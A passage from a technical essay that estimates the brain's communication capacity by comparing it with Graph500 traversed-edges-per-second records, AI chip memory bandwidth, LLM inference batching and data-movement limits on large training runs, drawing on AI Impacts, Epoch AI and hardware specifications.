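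The rate of 10 bits per second may matter more for memory than for traffic. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses could store about 50 terabytes. But a person who absorbed 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes, and the genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. If nothing else shapes the synapses, their weights contain about 10,000 times less information than they could hold. A program might then need far less than one byte of storage per synapse. It might still need as much memory traffic, because a simulation may have to expand a compact description of the weights into the full set before using them.

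## Benchmark comparison: traversed edges per second

AI Impacts compared the brain with computers by counting how many network links each can follow per second, instead of counting bytes. In the brain, a spike follows one link when it arrives at a synapse. For computers, the supercomputer benchmark Graph500 measures the rate. AI Impacts's method puts the brain at 18 trillion to 640 trillion links per second. The best computer followed about 24 trillion per second in 2014 and 410 trillion in November 2025. But following a link in Graph500 differs from delivering a spike in ways that could make the comparison wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

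### How Graph500 works

The Top500 list ranks supercomputers by arithmetic speed, which is a poor guide to how well they run programs that mostly look up data. Researchers from universities, national laboratories and industry introduced the Graph500 benchmark in 2010 to measure performance on such programs. A graph here is a set of points, called vertices, with links between them, called edges. In a social network, people are the vertices and friendships are the edges.

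Bader, Berry and colleagues (2017), in *Graph 500 Benchmarks 1 (“Search”) and 2 (“Shortest Path”)*, set out the procedure:

1. The computer generates a random graph with 16 times as many edges as vertices. Each edge has two ends, so the average vertex has 32 edges.
2. It stores the graph in whatever form suits it.
3. It picks 64 vertices at random as starting points.
4. From each starting point in turn, it carries out a breadth-first search. It finds all the neighbours of the starting vertex, then all of their neighbours, and so on until there are no new vertices to find. For each vertex, it records the "parent" from which the search got there.
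5. It divides the number of edges in the part of the graph it searched by the time the search took. The result is in traversed edges per second, or TEPS.

The score is the harmonic mean of the 64 results, a type of average that gives slow searches more weight.

NVIDIA publishes sample results in which one of its processors searched a graph with 268 million vertices and 4.3 billion edges. The fastest search took 1.46 seconds. If that search covered nearly the whole graph, the processor achieved about 2.9 billion TEPS.

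The random graph is deliberately uneven. To place each edge, the generator repeatedly halves the list of vertices, keeping the first half 76% of the time. After ten halvings, about 6% of all edge ends fall within 0.1% of the vertices. The generator then shuffles the vertices' numbers, so a vertex's neighbours could be anywhere in the computer's memory.

A breadth-first search involves almost no arithmetic. Kogge (2016), in *The BFS Kernel*, compared results submitted for different machines and found that scores rose strongly with memory bandwidth. However, the computer scientist Scott Beamer found that graph programs rarely use all of a system's memory bandwidth. Both findings can be right because each lookup in a search often depends on the result of an earlier one, so speed also depends on latency and on how many lookups the machine can handle at once. TEPS therefore measures communication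 in a broad sense rather than bandwidth alone.

### Edges that count without a visit

A computer can get a high score without following every edge. It can search forward by following all the edges from the vertices it has just reached. Late in a search, most of those edges lead to vertices it has already found, so it can switch to searching backward, checking the edges of each unreached vertex until one leads to a vertex it has reached. If half of a vertex's neighbours have been reached, it has to check only about two edges on average and can skip the other 30 or so.

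Kogge estimates that switching between the two directions at the best moments can reduce the number of edges the computer follows by up to a factor of ten. This doesn't lower the score, because its numerator is the number of edges in the graph. Kogge notes that an edge the search never follows still counts as one traversal.

A simulation of the brain can't use this shortcut. A search needs only one route to each vertex, but a neuron's voltage depends on all the spikes it receives, so the computer has to deliver every spike. A machine that scores 24 trillion TEPS may actually follow only a few trillion edges per second.

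### The estimate for the brain

To estimate the brain's TEPS, AI Impacts multiplied the number of synapses by the average firing rate, as many operation-based estimates also do:

- low estimate: 1.8e14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 1.8e13 TEPS
- high estimate: 3.2e14 synapses × 2 spikes per second = 6.4e14 TEPS

In November 2014, the highest-scoring computer was Sequoia, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, with 2.4e13 TEPS. The brain's figure was therefore between about 0.75 and 27 times Sequoia's. AI Impacts concluded that if communication is a major bottleneck for both brains and computers that do the same job, existing hardware could probably already match the brain's performance, or at least reach a thirtieth of it.

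At 0.2 spikes per second, which is close to what Lennie's energy calculation allows for the cortex, the brain's total would be 3.6e13 to 6.4e13 TEPS, or 1.5 to 2.7 times Sequoia's score.

The TEPS comparison sets the brain's average activity against a computer's best performance. If all neurons fired together at their brief peak of 100 spikes per second, the brain would reach 1.8e16 to 3.2e16 TEPS. Its energy supply could not support this, so the average is a reasonable measure of what the brain can sustain. However, activity in one region can rise far above the average for a short time, and a computer simulating that region would need spare capacity to keep up.

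### Is following an edge like delivering a spike?

AI Impacts assumed that following an edge is enough to reproduce the effect of a spike at a synapse. It considered whether a spike might carry more information, but one author expected this to change the result by less than a factor of about two.

The difference in work may be larger. When a search follows an edge, it only has to check whether it has already reached the vertex at the other end. To deliver a spike, a computer has to look up the synapse's weight and add it to the target neuron's input after the axon's delay. Graph500 lets computers leave out weights in a breadth-first search. A machine's TEPS therefore probably overstates how many spikes it could deliver per second, even before allowing for skipped edges.

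If only successful transmitter releases count as traversals, the synaptic failure rates that Laughlin and Sejnowski give would lower the brain's TEPS by a factor of two to ten. A simulation might still have to process each arriving spike to decide whether it triggers a release, so the lower figure would not necessarily reduce the computation required.

Network delays would also slow a real-time brain simulation more than they slow a graph search. The record-holding machine in November 2025 searched its whole graph in less than a tenth of a second. A search has only a few rounds, so a computer can combine many small messages into large ones before sending them. A real-time simulation that keeps spike times accurate to a millisecond may have to exchange spikes a thousand times per second, and it can combine only the messages that are ready in each millisecond.

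### Size and number of connections

The largest graph on the Graph500 list in 2014 had 2.2e12 vertices, about 22 times as many as the brain has neurons. But it had only 3.5e13 edges, and the brain has five to nine times as many synapses. AI Impacts calculated that a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400 connections on average, counting both incoming and outgoing, compared with 32 for a vertex in the benchmark.

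AI Impacts argued that the number of vertices matters little. A cluster of ten linked vertices with ten edges each has roughly 90 edges to the outside, and a computer could treat it much like a single vertex with 90 edges. Dividing the benchmark's largest graph into groups of 22 vertices gives as many groups as the brain has neurons, with about 700 edges each. This is much closer to a neuron's number of connections than the 32 edges of a single vertex, but the brain still has five to nine times as many connections.

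Each edge also takes slightly more work to handle when there are more edges, because the computer needs longer numbers to identify them. AI Impacts expected the total work to grow as the number of edges times its logarithm. Going from 3.5e13 edges to the number in the brain would then add only 5% to 7% to the work per edge.

That calculation assumes that the graph fits in the computer's memory. When it doesn't, the computer can be much slower, as Kogge's data on Blue Gene/Q machines, the family that includes Sequoia, show. The best run with 17 million vertices per node (one of the small computers that make up a supercomputer) achieved 375 million TEPS per node. A run with 1.07 billion vertices per node had only one byte of memory per edge, far too little to hold the graph, and achieved 9.4 million TEPS per node, a fortieth as much.

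Sequoia's TEPS score alone is not enough to tell whether it could have held a map of the brain's connections in memory. Identifying one of 1e11 neurons takes 37 bits, or five bytes when rounded up. With one more byte for the weight, each synapse would take six bytes, so 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses would need 1.1 to 1.9 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Sequoia had about 1.6 petabytes, enough for the low estimate but not the high one.

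A graph with as many connections per vertex as the brain could also produce a misleadingly high score. A perfect search follows about one edge per vertex, which is one edge in 16 in the benchmark's graphs but would be one in 1,800 to 3,200 in a graph like the brain's. A computer could then skip almost all the edges, and its TEPS might rise enormously even though the computer was no better at delivering spikes.

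### Local connections

Most of the brain's connections are local, while Graph500 removes any locality that a computer could exploit. AI Impacts therefore expected the brain's network to be somewhat easier to handle than the benchmark's.

Kogge found that performance drops sharply once a graph is spread over separate memories that communicate through a network. For the sparsest problems, it took 10 to 1,000 nodes with separate memories to match the best machine with a single shared memory. A computer that kept most deliveries within one memory might avoid much of this loss.

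Simulating the brain on 8,192 processors, the number used in the November 2025 record, would put about 12 million neurons on each. That is close to the neighbourhood of 10 million neurons that Christiano used to define short-distance traffic. In Christiano's totals, about 1% of traffic crosses the brain. The share passing between processors would be higher, because neurons near the edge of one neighbourhood also connect to neurons in the next. If the neurons were instead assigned to processors at random, roughly as the benchmark's shuffling does with vertices, over 99.9% of connections would link different processors.

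The pattern of connections also matters. The benchmark publisher SPEC, in its documentation for *854.graph500_s*, cites a study that found that this type of random graph can model real networks effectively. AI Impacts noted that both the brain and the benchmark's graphs have some vertices with many connections and others with few, but had not compared them in depth. Highly connected vertices can cause problems by giving some computing nodes more work than others. According to Kogge, uneven distribution of edges made Blue Gene/Q machines scale less well beyond 16 racks.

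### Fixed and reprogrammable wiring

AI Impacts gives the brain a TEPS figure by counting signals in one particular network, so the figure doesn't mean that a brain could run Graph500. A computer with the same TEPS would be far more flexible, because it could load any graph that fits in its memory, and nobody knows how to make a brain do the same.

Simulating a brain does not require most of that flexibility, because the computer only has to handle one network and can prepare for it in advance. Graph500 machines already prepare their graphs this way. In one Graph500 run, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku took 2,389 seconds, about 40 minutes, to build its graph. At the speed it achieved, each search then took about half a second. The benchmark reports the building time separately and does not count it in the TEPS score.

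A simulation could spread such overhead over a long run, but only while the connections stayed the same. Changing a synapse's weight is easy, since the computer just overwrites a number. Adding and removing synapses, as the brain does, would mean updating the stored graph during the run. Graph500's rules forbid changing the graph between searches, so its scores don't measure how quickly a computer could make such updates.

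### Records since 2014

The best score has risen about 17-fold since AI Impacts made its comparison. Fugaku's scores come from announcements by Graph 500 (2020, 2023) and from *Fugaku Tops Graph500 Ranking* (2025) by RIKEN, the research institute that runs the machine. NVIDIA announced the latest record, which it set on a commercial cluster in Dallas with 8,192 of its H100 processors.

| List | Machine | Trillion TEPS | Multiple of the brain's low estimate | Share of the brain's high estimate |
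|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Sequoia | 24 | 1.3 | 4% |
| November 2020 | Fugaku | 103 | 5.7 | 16% |
| June 2023 | Fugaku | 137 | 7.6 | 21% |
| June 2025 | Fugaku | 204 | 11 | 32% |
| November 2025 | 8,192 H100s | 410 | 23 | 64% |

In mid-June 2026, Graph 500 still showed November 2025 as its latest list, so a more recent one may include a higher score.

Fugaku's score nearly doubled between 2020 and 2025 on the same machine, so much of the gain must have come from better software. ACN Newswire (2022) reports that a run at 103 trillion TEPS used all 158,976 of Fugaku's nodes, while a later entry reached 139 trillion with 152,064. TEPS therefore depends on how much work the program avoids as well as on how much data the hardware can move. The brain's figure is a plain count of deliveries, so it has no equivalent of better software.

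Faster arithmetic does not guarantee a higher score. The American supercomputer Frontier was faster at arithmetic than Fugaku, but it scored 30 trillion TEPS on the list where Fugaku scored 139 trillion. This variation complicates converting the brain's TEPS into FLOP/s.

The H100 cluster's graph had 2.2 trillion vertices and 35 trillion edges, about the same size as Sequoia's in 2014. The brain has five to nine times as many synapses as the graph had edges. If the cluster could keep the same speed on a graph as large as the brain's, it would follow every connection 1.3 to 2.3 times per second. That would be enough for AI Impacts' low and middle estimates of the firing rate, and roughly enough for the high one.

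There are two reasons to doubt that the cluster could do this. First, if it follows only a tenth of the edges counted in its score, the rate falls to between 0.13 and 0.23 times per second, similar to the firing rate that Lennie's energy calculation allows. Second, its H100s have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or about 0.66 petabytes altogether, but the brain's synapses would need 1.1 to 1.9 petabytes at six bytes each. Fugaku has 4.9 petabytes, so it could store the connections, though its score is half as high.

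NVIDIA's software sends small messages to where the data are stored and processes them there, which avoids moving the graph itself between nodes. Similarly, a spike arrives at a synapse, where the weight is already stored. Unlike a synapse, however, each H100 still has to fetch data from its own memory before it can process a message.

### The price forecast

AI Impacts also estimated what it would cost to match the brain's TEPS. In 2015, a billion TEPS cost about $0.26 per hour, so matching the brain would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 per hour. The group's rough guess was that TEPS per dollar would grow tenfold every four years, though it stressed that this rate was very uncertain. On that trend, the price would fall below $100 per hour, which AI Impacts used as the cost of a well-paid person, between 2022 and 2029.

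The November 2025 record can be used to check this. It reached 410 trillion TEPS on 8,192 H100s, or about 50 billion per H100. At that rate, matching the low estimate for the brain would take 360 H100s, and matching the high estimate would take about 12,800. To keep the total below $100 per hour, each H100 would have to cost less than 28 cents per hour for the low estimate and less than one cent per hour for the high estimate.

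At an illustrative price of $2 per H100 per hour, matching the brain would cost about $720 per hour at the low end and $25,600 at the high end. A billion TEPS would cost four cents per hour, 6.5 times less than in 2015. The forecast implied that the price would fall about 420-fold over the same ten and a half years, which would require an H100 to cost about three cents per hour. Even at a quarter of the illustrative price, progress would have been far slower than AI Impacts expected.

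NVIDIA claims that its run delivered three times the performance per dollar of a comparable top-ten system with about 9,000 nodes. The record may therefore be a favourable case for a machine of this size.

Slow growth at the top of the list supports the same conclusion. The best score rose from 24 trillion to 410 trillion TEPS in 11 years, or about tenfold every nine years, without adjusting for cost. Kogge observed in 2016 that the best scores were not growing much. A machine designed for high TEPS could still be cheaper, since few buyers choose a supercomputer for its Graph500 score. But AI Impacts expected communication to be hard to improve with custom hardware, and its forecast still assumed faster progress than the leading general-purpose machines have made.

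### TEPS per watt

The brain runs on about 20 watts, so AI Impacts' estimates give it between 900 billion and 32 trillion TEPS per watt. Graph 500's *November 2025 Green* (2025) ranks computers by the same measure, with separate lists for small and large graphs. The table shows the leader of each list, along with a large multi-node machine and an estimate for the H100 cluster. That estimate includes only the power drawn by the H100s, at their maximum of 700 watts each.

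| System | Nodes | Edges or synapses | Billion TEPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-HNU | 1 | 1.1 billion | 22 |
| Tianhe Exa-node Prototype | 1 | 17 billion | 6.3 |
| TSUBAME4.0 | 128 | 34 billion | 0.014 |
| 8,192 H100s (estimate) | just over 1,000 | 35 trillion | 0.07 |
| Human brain | – | 180 to 320 trillion | 900 to 32,000 |

The brain is 40 to 1,400 times as efficient as the best single machine, Tianhe-HNU, and about 13,000 to 450,000 times as efficient as the H100 cluster. The comparison with the cluster is more informative because the cluster's graph is much closer in size to the brain's. Even on the low estimate, the brain has about 170,000 times as many synapses as Tianhe-HNU's graph has edges.

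Ten machines like Tianhe-HNU would match the low estimate of the brain's traversed edges per second while using less than a kilowatt. However, they could not store the brain's connections, and a system large enough to store them would have to send most of its messages over a network unless it could take advantage of local connections. The top machine on the larger-graph list ran its search on a single node. TSUBAME4.0, with 128 nodes, searched a graph only twice as large and was more than 400 times less efficient.

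Tianhe-HNU's score also shows how much skipping edges can raise a score. At 1.8 trillion TEPS, it searched a graph with 1.1 billion edges in about 0.6 milliseconds. Reading every edge in that time, at four bytes each, would take 7.4 terabytes per second, far more than an ordinary 64-core processor can read from memory, so it almost certainly skipped most of them. Counting only the edges a computer follows would increase the brain's advantage, perhaps by another factor of ten.

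Much of this advantage comes from the brain storing its weights at the synapses, where they are used. A computer that has to fetch a pair of 32-bit numbers from memory for each delivery, to find the target and its weight, would use 1.3 nanojoules per fetch, by Dally and colleagues' figure. At AI Impacts' lowest estimate of 18 trillion deliveries per second, these fetches would take about 23 kilowatts, over 1,000 times the power of the whole brain. Arithmetic and sending messages between processors would use additional energy.

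## Measurements of AI hardware: when moving data sets the speed

AI chips also have to fetch weights from memory. Fetching them can take hundreds of times as long as the arithmetic when a chatbot writes an answer for one person, but the arithmetic may take longer when the same chip processes that person's question. Whether fetching or arithmetic limits the speed depends mainly on how many operations the chip performs with each byte it fetches.

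### The roofline model

Computer designers predict a chip's speed on a task with the roofline model:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two values. On a graph, attainable speed rises in a straight line as operations per byte increase, then levels off at the chip's peak, forming a shape like the edge of a roof.

NVIDIA lists a peak of 1.75e16 operations per second on 8-bit numbers and a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second for Rubin, a graphics processor (GPU) that went into full production in 2026. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a break-even point of 911 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of tasks that do fewer operations per byte than this, and arithmetic limits the rest.

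Multiplying two large matrices (grids of numbers) takes far more operations per byte than this threshold. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. At best, the chip reads both matrices once and writes the result once, which moves 3n² bytes at one byte per number. That is about 2n/3 operations per byte, or 6,667 when n is 10,000. Memory bandwidth limits the speed only when n falls below about 1,370.

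Generating text for one user falls far below this threshold of operations per byte. A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before. For every token, the chip must read all the weights the model uses, but it performs only one multiplication and one addition with each. At one byte per weight, that is two operations per byte. The table assumes a model that uses 100 billion weights for every token.

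| Task on one Rubin GPU | Operations per byte | Time for arithmetic | Time for memory | Share of peak arithmetic speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two matrices, n = 10,000 | 6,667 | 114 microseconds | 16 microseconds | 100% |
| Generate one token for one user | 2 | 11 microseconds | 5,200 microseconds | 0.2% |

The token needs only a tenth as much arithmetic as the matrix multiplication but takes about 46 times as long.

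Real systems reach neither limit. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted a similar model to 111 real runs of a large language model on NVIDIA chips. The systems achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. The second figure is lower partly because it also includes time spent sending data between chips. If the same percentages applied to Rubin, a task would need nearly 2,000 operations per byte to keep the arithmetic units busy. In the measured runs, each token also took an extra 5 milliseconds regardless of the number of users. *LIMINAL* (2025), another model of text generation, includes such delays by describing hardware in terms of arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the time chips need to synchronise.

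### Sharing weights between users

A company that serves many users can generate a token for each of them at the same time. The chip then reads each weight once and uses it for the whole group, called a batch. With B users it performs about 2B operations per byte, so a Rubin GPU would reach its break-even point at around 456 users.

Users can't share everything, though. The model also stores intermediate results for each user's text, in what engineers call the key-value cache, and it has to read them again for every new token. Epoch AI calculated the effect for Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 chips from NVIDIA's previous generation. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, which the rack's memory can deliver in 0.87 milliseconds. If each of B users supplies 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000, the totals for the batch are:

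- moving data: 869 + 0.5B milliseconds
- arithmetic: 1.5B milliseconds

The rack can do arithmetic and move data at the same time by reading some users' prompts while it writes other users' answers. Its speed depends on whichever takes longer in total, and the two take equal time at about 870 users. Going from 100 users to 870 raises the rack's total output about sixfold and slows each user's text by only 30%. Beyond 870, adding users makes everyone wait longer without raising total output. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the two times are equal at 130 users, because the arithmetic of relating tokens to one another grows faster with prompt length than the data traffic does.

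*Token economics* (2026) reports that AI companies charge about six times as much for text that arrives about 2.5 times as fast, since faster service requires smaller batches, in which fewer users share the cost of reading the weights. It also argues that no company could offer a slow service at a tenth of the normal price, because at normal batch sizes reading the weights already adds little to the cost per user, and the remaining costs are specific to each user.

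One user can provide a small batch through speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. According to Epoch AI, this can triple the speed of generating text at a given batch size. A prompt provides a much larger batch, because the model already has all 8,000 tokens and can process them together.

A brain has few opportunities of this kind, because it serves one body and can't share a synapse among hundreds of people. It also can't process much of its input together, because most of it hasn't arrived yet. A computer simulating one person spike by spike would be close to the single-user case in the table, because it would use each weight it reads for about one addition. Simulating many copies of the same person would help only while the copies had identical weights, which learning would soon change, and their spikes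 reached the same synapses at about the same time.

### The energy of reading a weight

Current specifications can also be used to estimate how much more energy a chip needs to read a weight than to use it. Ma and Patterson give rough figures of 1,638 gigabytes per second and 40 watts for one stack of high-bandwidth memory, the type that AI chips use. At those figures, reading takes about 3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, or 24 for an 8-bit weight.

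NVIDIA lists 7e20 8-bit operations per second for a 100-megawatt site full of Rubin GPUs, or 0.14 picojoules per operation. The site's power also runs memory, networks and other equipment, so this figure overstates the energy of the arithmetic. Even so, reading a weight takes about 170 times as much energy as one operation. When a chip generates a token for one user, it does only two operations with each weight it reads, so the reading takes about 85 times as much energy as the arithmetic. With 456 users in the batch, the arithmetic takes five times as much energy as the reading.

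### Has memory fallen further behind?

Memory speed lags behind arithmetic speed, a problem engineers call the memory wall. Epoch AI estimates that the arithmetic speed of GPUs doubled about every 2.3 years.

Network bandwidth has sometimes kept up with arithmetic speed better than memory bandwidth has. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) lists specifications for NVIDIA's eight-GPU systems. Between the V100 generation of 2017 and the H100 generation of 2022, 16-bit arithmetic speed and network bandwidth both grew eightfold, while memory bandwidth grew only 3.7-fold.

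Since then, the trend has depended on how many bits each number has. An H100 can perform about 2e15 8-bit operations per second and read 3.35 terabytes per second from memory. Rubin is almost nine times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic and has nearly six times the bandwidth, so the break-even point rose from about 600 operations per byte to 911. But its 16-bit arithmetic is only four times as fast, so the 16-bit break-even point fell from about 300 to 208. Much of the recent growth in arithmetic speed comes from using shorter numbers. Shorter numbers also reduce the data that has to move, so operations per byte can exaggerate how far memory bandwidth has fallen behind arithmetic speed.

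Announced memory bandwidth may also be hard to deliver. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported 22 terabytes per second for each Rubin GPU. NVIDIA now lists 19.2, with the 4-bit arithmetic speed unchanged.

High-bandwidth memory rose from about half of the cost of AI chip components at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Epoch AI estimated that the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 had reached 70 million terabytes per second and was growing 4.1-fold per year, while their combined arithmetic speed (in FLOP/s) was growing 3.4-fold. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic capacity. Measuring FLOP/s alone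 would have left out much of that improvement, and Epoch AI now compares chips with an index that includes memory and communication between chips.

### Dense and sparse problems on supercomputers

Supercomputer rankings use one test that favors fast arithmetic and another that favors fast data movement. The main test, High Performance Linpack (HPL), solves a huge set of equations in which nearly every unknown appears in every equation, mostly by multiplying large matrices. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient test (HPCG) solves equations that each involve only a few unknowns, so the computer performs very few operations with each number it fetches. The HPCG score also depends on the network between processors.

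TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives both scores in petaflops, or 1e15 FLOP/s, for June 2026:

| System | HPL (dense) | HPCG (sparse) | Sparse speed as a share of dense speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan, United States | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Frontier, United States | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku, Japan | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |
| CHIE-4, Japan | 135 | 3.8 | 2.8% |

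LineShine reached 80% of its theoretical peak on the dense test but less than 1% on the sparse one. It is five times as fast as Fugaku on dense equations but only 1.4 times as fast on sparse ones. Fugaku, which also led Graph500 for years, was much better at problems that depend on moving data than its arithmetic speed would suggest. TOP500 (2026) announced that the ten leading systems were the same in November 2026.

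Using numbers with fewer bits widens the gap. CHIE-4, which uses NVIDIA's B200 chips, ran a mixed-precision version of the dense test 24 times as fast as the standard version. Like the matrix in HPCG, the brain's connections are sparse, so HPCG is a closer comparison than HPL, although neither test involves delivering spikes.

### Training across thousands of chips

In each gradient step of training, a language model predicts every token in a batch of text. The computer then calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce the errors, and updates them all. A batch often contains millions of tokens, so a chip uses each weight many times after loading it. But training a large model takes thousands of chips, and they have to exchange results during every step.

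Engineers divide the work in four ways, which they usually combine:

| Method | How it divides the work | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Each group of chips has the whole model and processes different text | Proposed changes to all the weights, once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | Each chip has part of every matrix | Partial results, after every one or two matrix multiplications |
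| Pipeline parallelism | Each chip has some of the model's layers | Results passed from one group of layers to the next |
| Expert parallelism | Each chip has some of the model's "experts", alternative blocks of weights | Tokens sent to the chosen experts, in every layer |

Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion weights, trained on 4,096 GPUs with 64-way data, 8-way tensor and 8-way pipeline parallelism. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give formulas for the traffic, and its batch of 4.2 million tokens and layer width of 12,288 numbers can go straight into them:

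- **Data parallelism:** 2 × 180 billion × 63, or about 23 trillion numbers per step.
- **Pipeline parallelism:** 2 × 4.2 million × 12,288 × 7, or about 0.7 trillion numbers per step.
- **Tensor parallelism:** 4 × 4.2 million × 12,288 × 7, or about 1.4 trillion numbers per step for every layer.

Tensor parallelism therefore moves twice as much data in a single layer as pipeline parallelism moves for the whole model, so engineers mostly keep it within groups of chips with very fast links. Combining methods reduces the total traffic, because the traffic from each method grows with the number of ways it divides the work, while the number of chips grows with the product of those numbers, as in 64 × 8 × 8.

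### How large a training run can get

Larger models are harder to train efficiently because they make each chip's share of the work smaller. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per weight, so doubling the weights also doubles the text and quadruples the total arithmetic. If the batch stays the same size, the arithmetic in each step only doubles. To finish in the same time, four times as many chips have to share a step with twice as much work. Each chip gets smaller matrices and does fewer operations per byte, until it eventually falls below its break-even point.

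Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs to find the size at which chips fall below 80% of the speed that one chip can sustain alone. For H100s, the threshold was 2e28 total operations for ordinary models and 7e28 for sparse models, which use only some of their weights for each token. For A100s, the previous generation, the threshold was 3e28 for ordinary models. The H100 has a lower threshold because its arithmetic speed improved more than its ability to move data.

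The threshold rises most when links have both higher bandwidth and shorter delays. Cutting every delay tenfold raised it to 1e29 for ordinary models, and giving all H100s the fast links they normally have only within a group of eight raised it to 4e29. Doing both raised it to 5e31. The calculation is very sensitive to its assumptions, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat their formulas' results as accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred.

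A larger run would still be possible with poor efficiency, but only up to a limit that adding chips could not raise. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calculates this limit from delay alone. In a model with 120 layers, each training step needs two matrix multiplications per layer on the way forward and two on the way back, or 480 in a row. If each takes at least 9 microseconds, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, and three months allow about 1.8 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per step and 20 tokens per weight, the largest possible model has nearly 400 trillion weights, and training it takes about 2e31 operations.

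One matrix multiplication in Falcon-180B's training takes about a millisecond on an A100, so delays of a few microseconds hardly matter at that size. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list used about 5e26 operations. *Model size scaling*, a forum post, estimates that the largest runs of 2026 use about 1.3e27 and that runs will reach 2e28 by 2028. If the 2026 estimate is right, the largest runs are about a factor of 15 below the threshold for H100s.

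Larger batches could raise the threshold greatly, because they give each chip more work per step and reduce the number of steps. Beyond some point, making batches larger stops helping the model learn, and nobody knew exactly how that point changes with model size. Shortly before Epoch AI published its analysis, Zhang and colleagues reported that usable batches grow faster than Epoch AI had assumed. Using their formula, Epoch AI found that efficiency starts to fall at about 3e30 operations instead of 2e28.

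Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The sites would use data parallelism, which requires them to communicate only once per step. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres through fibre, a small delay if each step lasts a second or more. Tensor parallelism over the same distance would add such a delay hundreds of times per step.

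### How the systems of 2026 respond

In 2026 systems, fast links connect much larger groups of chips. The V100, A100 and H100 systems that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled had eight GPUs per group, while a Rubin rack has 72. NVIDIA lists 3 terabytes per second for each GPU's links within the rack but 0.45 for its connection to the wider network. Larger groups should help with training. For H100s in larger groups with similar fast links, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that bandwidth would stop being the main constraint and that delays would start to reduce efficiency at about 3e30 operations.

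Optical links reduce the energy needed to send data between racks. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown* reports that a new NVIDIA network switch, with optical parts built into the same package as the chip, has five times the power efficiency of earlier versions.

Stacking memory beside the processor shortens the distance between the weights and the arithmetic units. High-bandwidth memory has up to 16 layers of chips and, by Ma and Patterson's figures, uses about a tenth as much energy per bit as an ordinary memory module. They suggest building arithmetic units into the bottom layer of the stack, which would cut power by another factor of two or three. Heat is the main difficulty, because a stack has less surface to cool. One solution is to run the arithmetic units slowly, since text generation needs little arithmetic per byte.

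Groq and Cerebras tried to avoid external memory by building chips that kept all the weights on the chip, but language models outgrew the space, and both companies later had to add external memory. NVIDIA now sells racks of Groq chips to work alongside Rubin, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* explains that the different chips handle different phases of the work. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that no single design dominates because bandwidth, capacity and flexibility trade off against one another.

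Sparse models reduce the arithmetic by using only a few of their experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 256 to draw from. A single user's token needs only some of the weights, but the tokens in a large batch use different experts, so the chips read nearly all of the weights. *Token economics* estimates the best batch size at about 300 times the model's sparsity, so a model that uses a tenth of its weights per token needs a batch of about 3,000. Sparse models also need more memory and more messages between chips, and Ma and Patterson conclude that these models make text generation harder for the hardware.

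### Why brains may not have the same bottleneck

Data movement clearly limits AI machines when they write text for a few users or solve sparse equations, but a brain would leave most of that data in place. In a model with Falcon-180B's dimensions, the two main matrices in each layer contain 1.2 billion weights, while a token passes only 12,288 numbers from one layer to the next. If the weights stayed where the arithmetic happened, as they do at synapses, the machine would avoid the weight traffic, and the traffic between layers is only about a hundred-thousandth as large. The single-user bottleneck is therefore weak evidence about brains, even though it is strong evidence about machines that keep memory and arithmetic apart.

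Idle arithmetic units are also weak evidence about what is scarce in a brain. Ma and Patterson point out that GPUs are based on designs for training, which needs a lot of arithmetic, and that none has been designed only for running language models. A chip that only generated text for one user could lose most of its arithmetic units without slowing down. Evolution had no comparable reason to give neurons hundreds of times more processing capacity than their inputs could use.

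The limits on training come from a method that brains do not appear to use. Thousands of chips must have the same updated weights before each new step, and the delay limit comes from fitting nearly two billion such steps into three months. A synapse can change in response to local activity without waiting for the rest of the brain, and a person has decades to learn.

Links between distant chips are a better comparison for the brain's long axons, because both take up space and energy. But we still can't infer from these machines whether long axons limit thought. On the same Rubin rack, the links between chips may be the bottleneck for one way of dividing a model and hardly matter for another, and nobody knows how the brain divides its work.

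## From communication to computation: ratios taken from engineered machines

To estimate the brain's computing power from its communication, Carlsmith needs a ratio between the two, which in practice comes from machines. If machines that move as much data as the brain, or traverse as many edges, typically perform Y FLOP/s, then about Y FLOP/s is probably enough to do what the brain does. Y can range from below 1e12 to above 1e19, depending on the machine, the number format, and the brain feature being matched.

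### Guessing one ability from another

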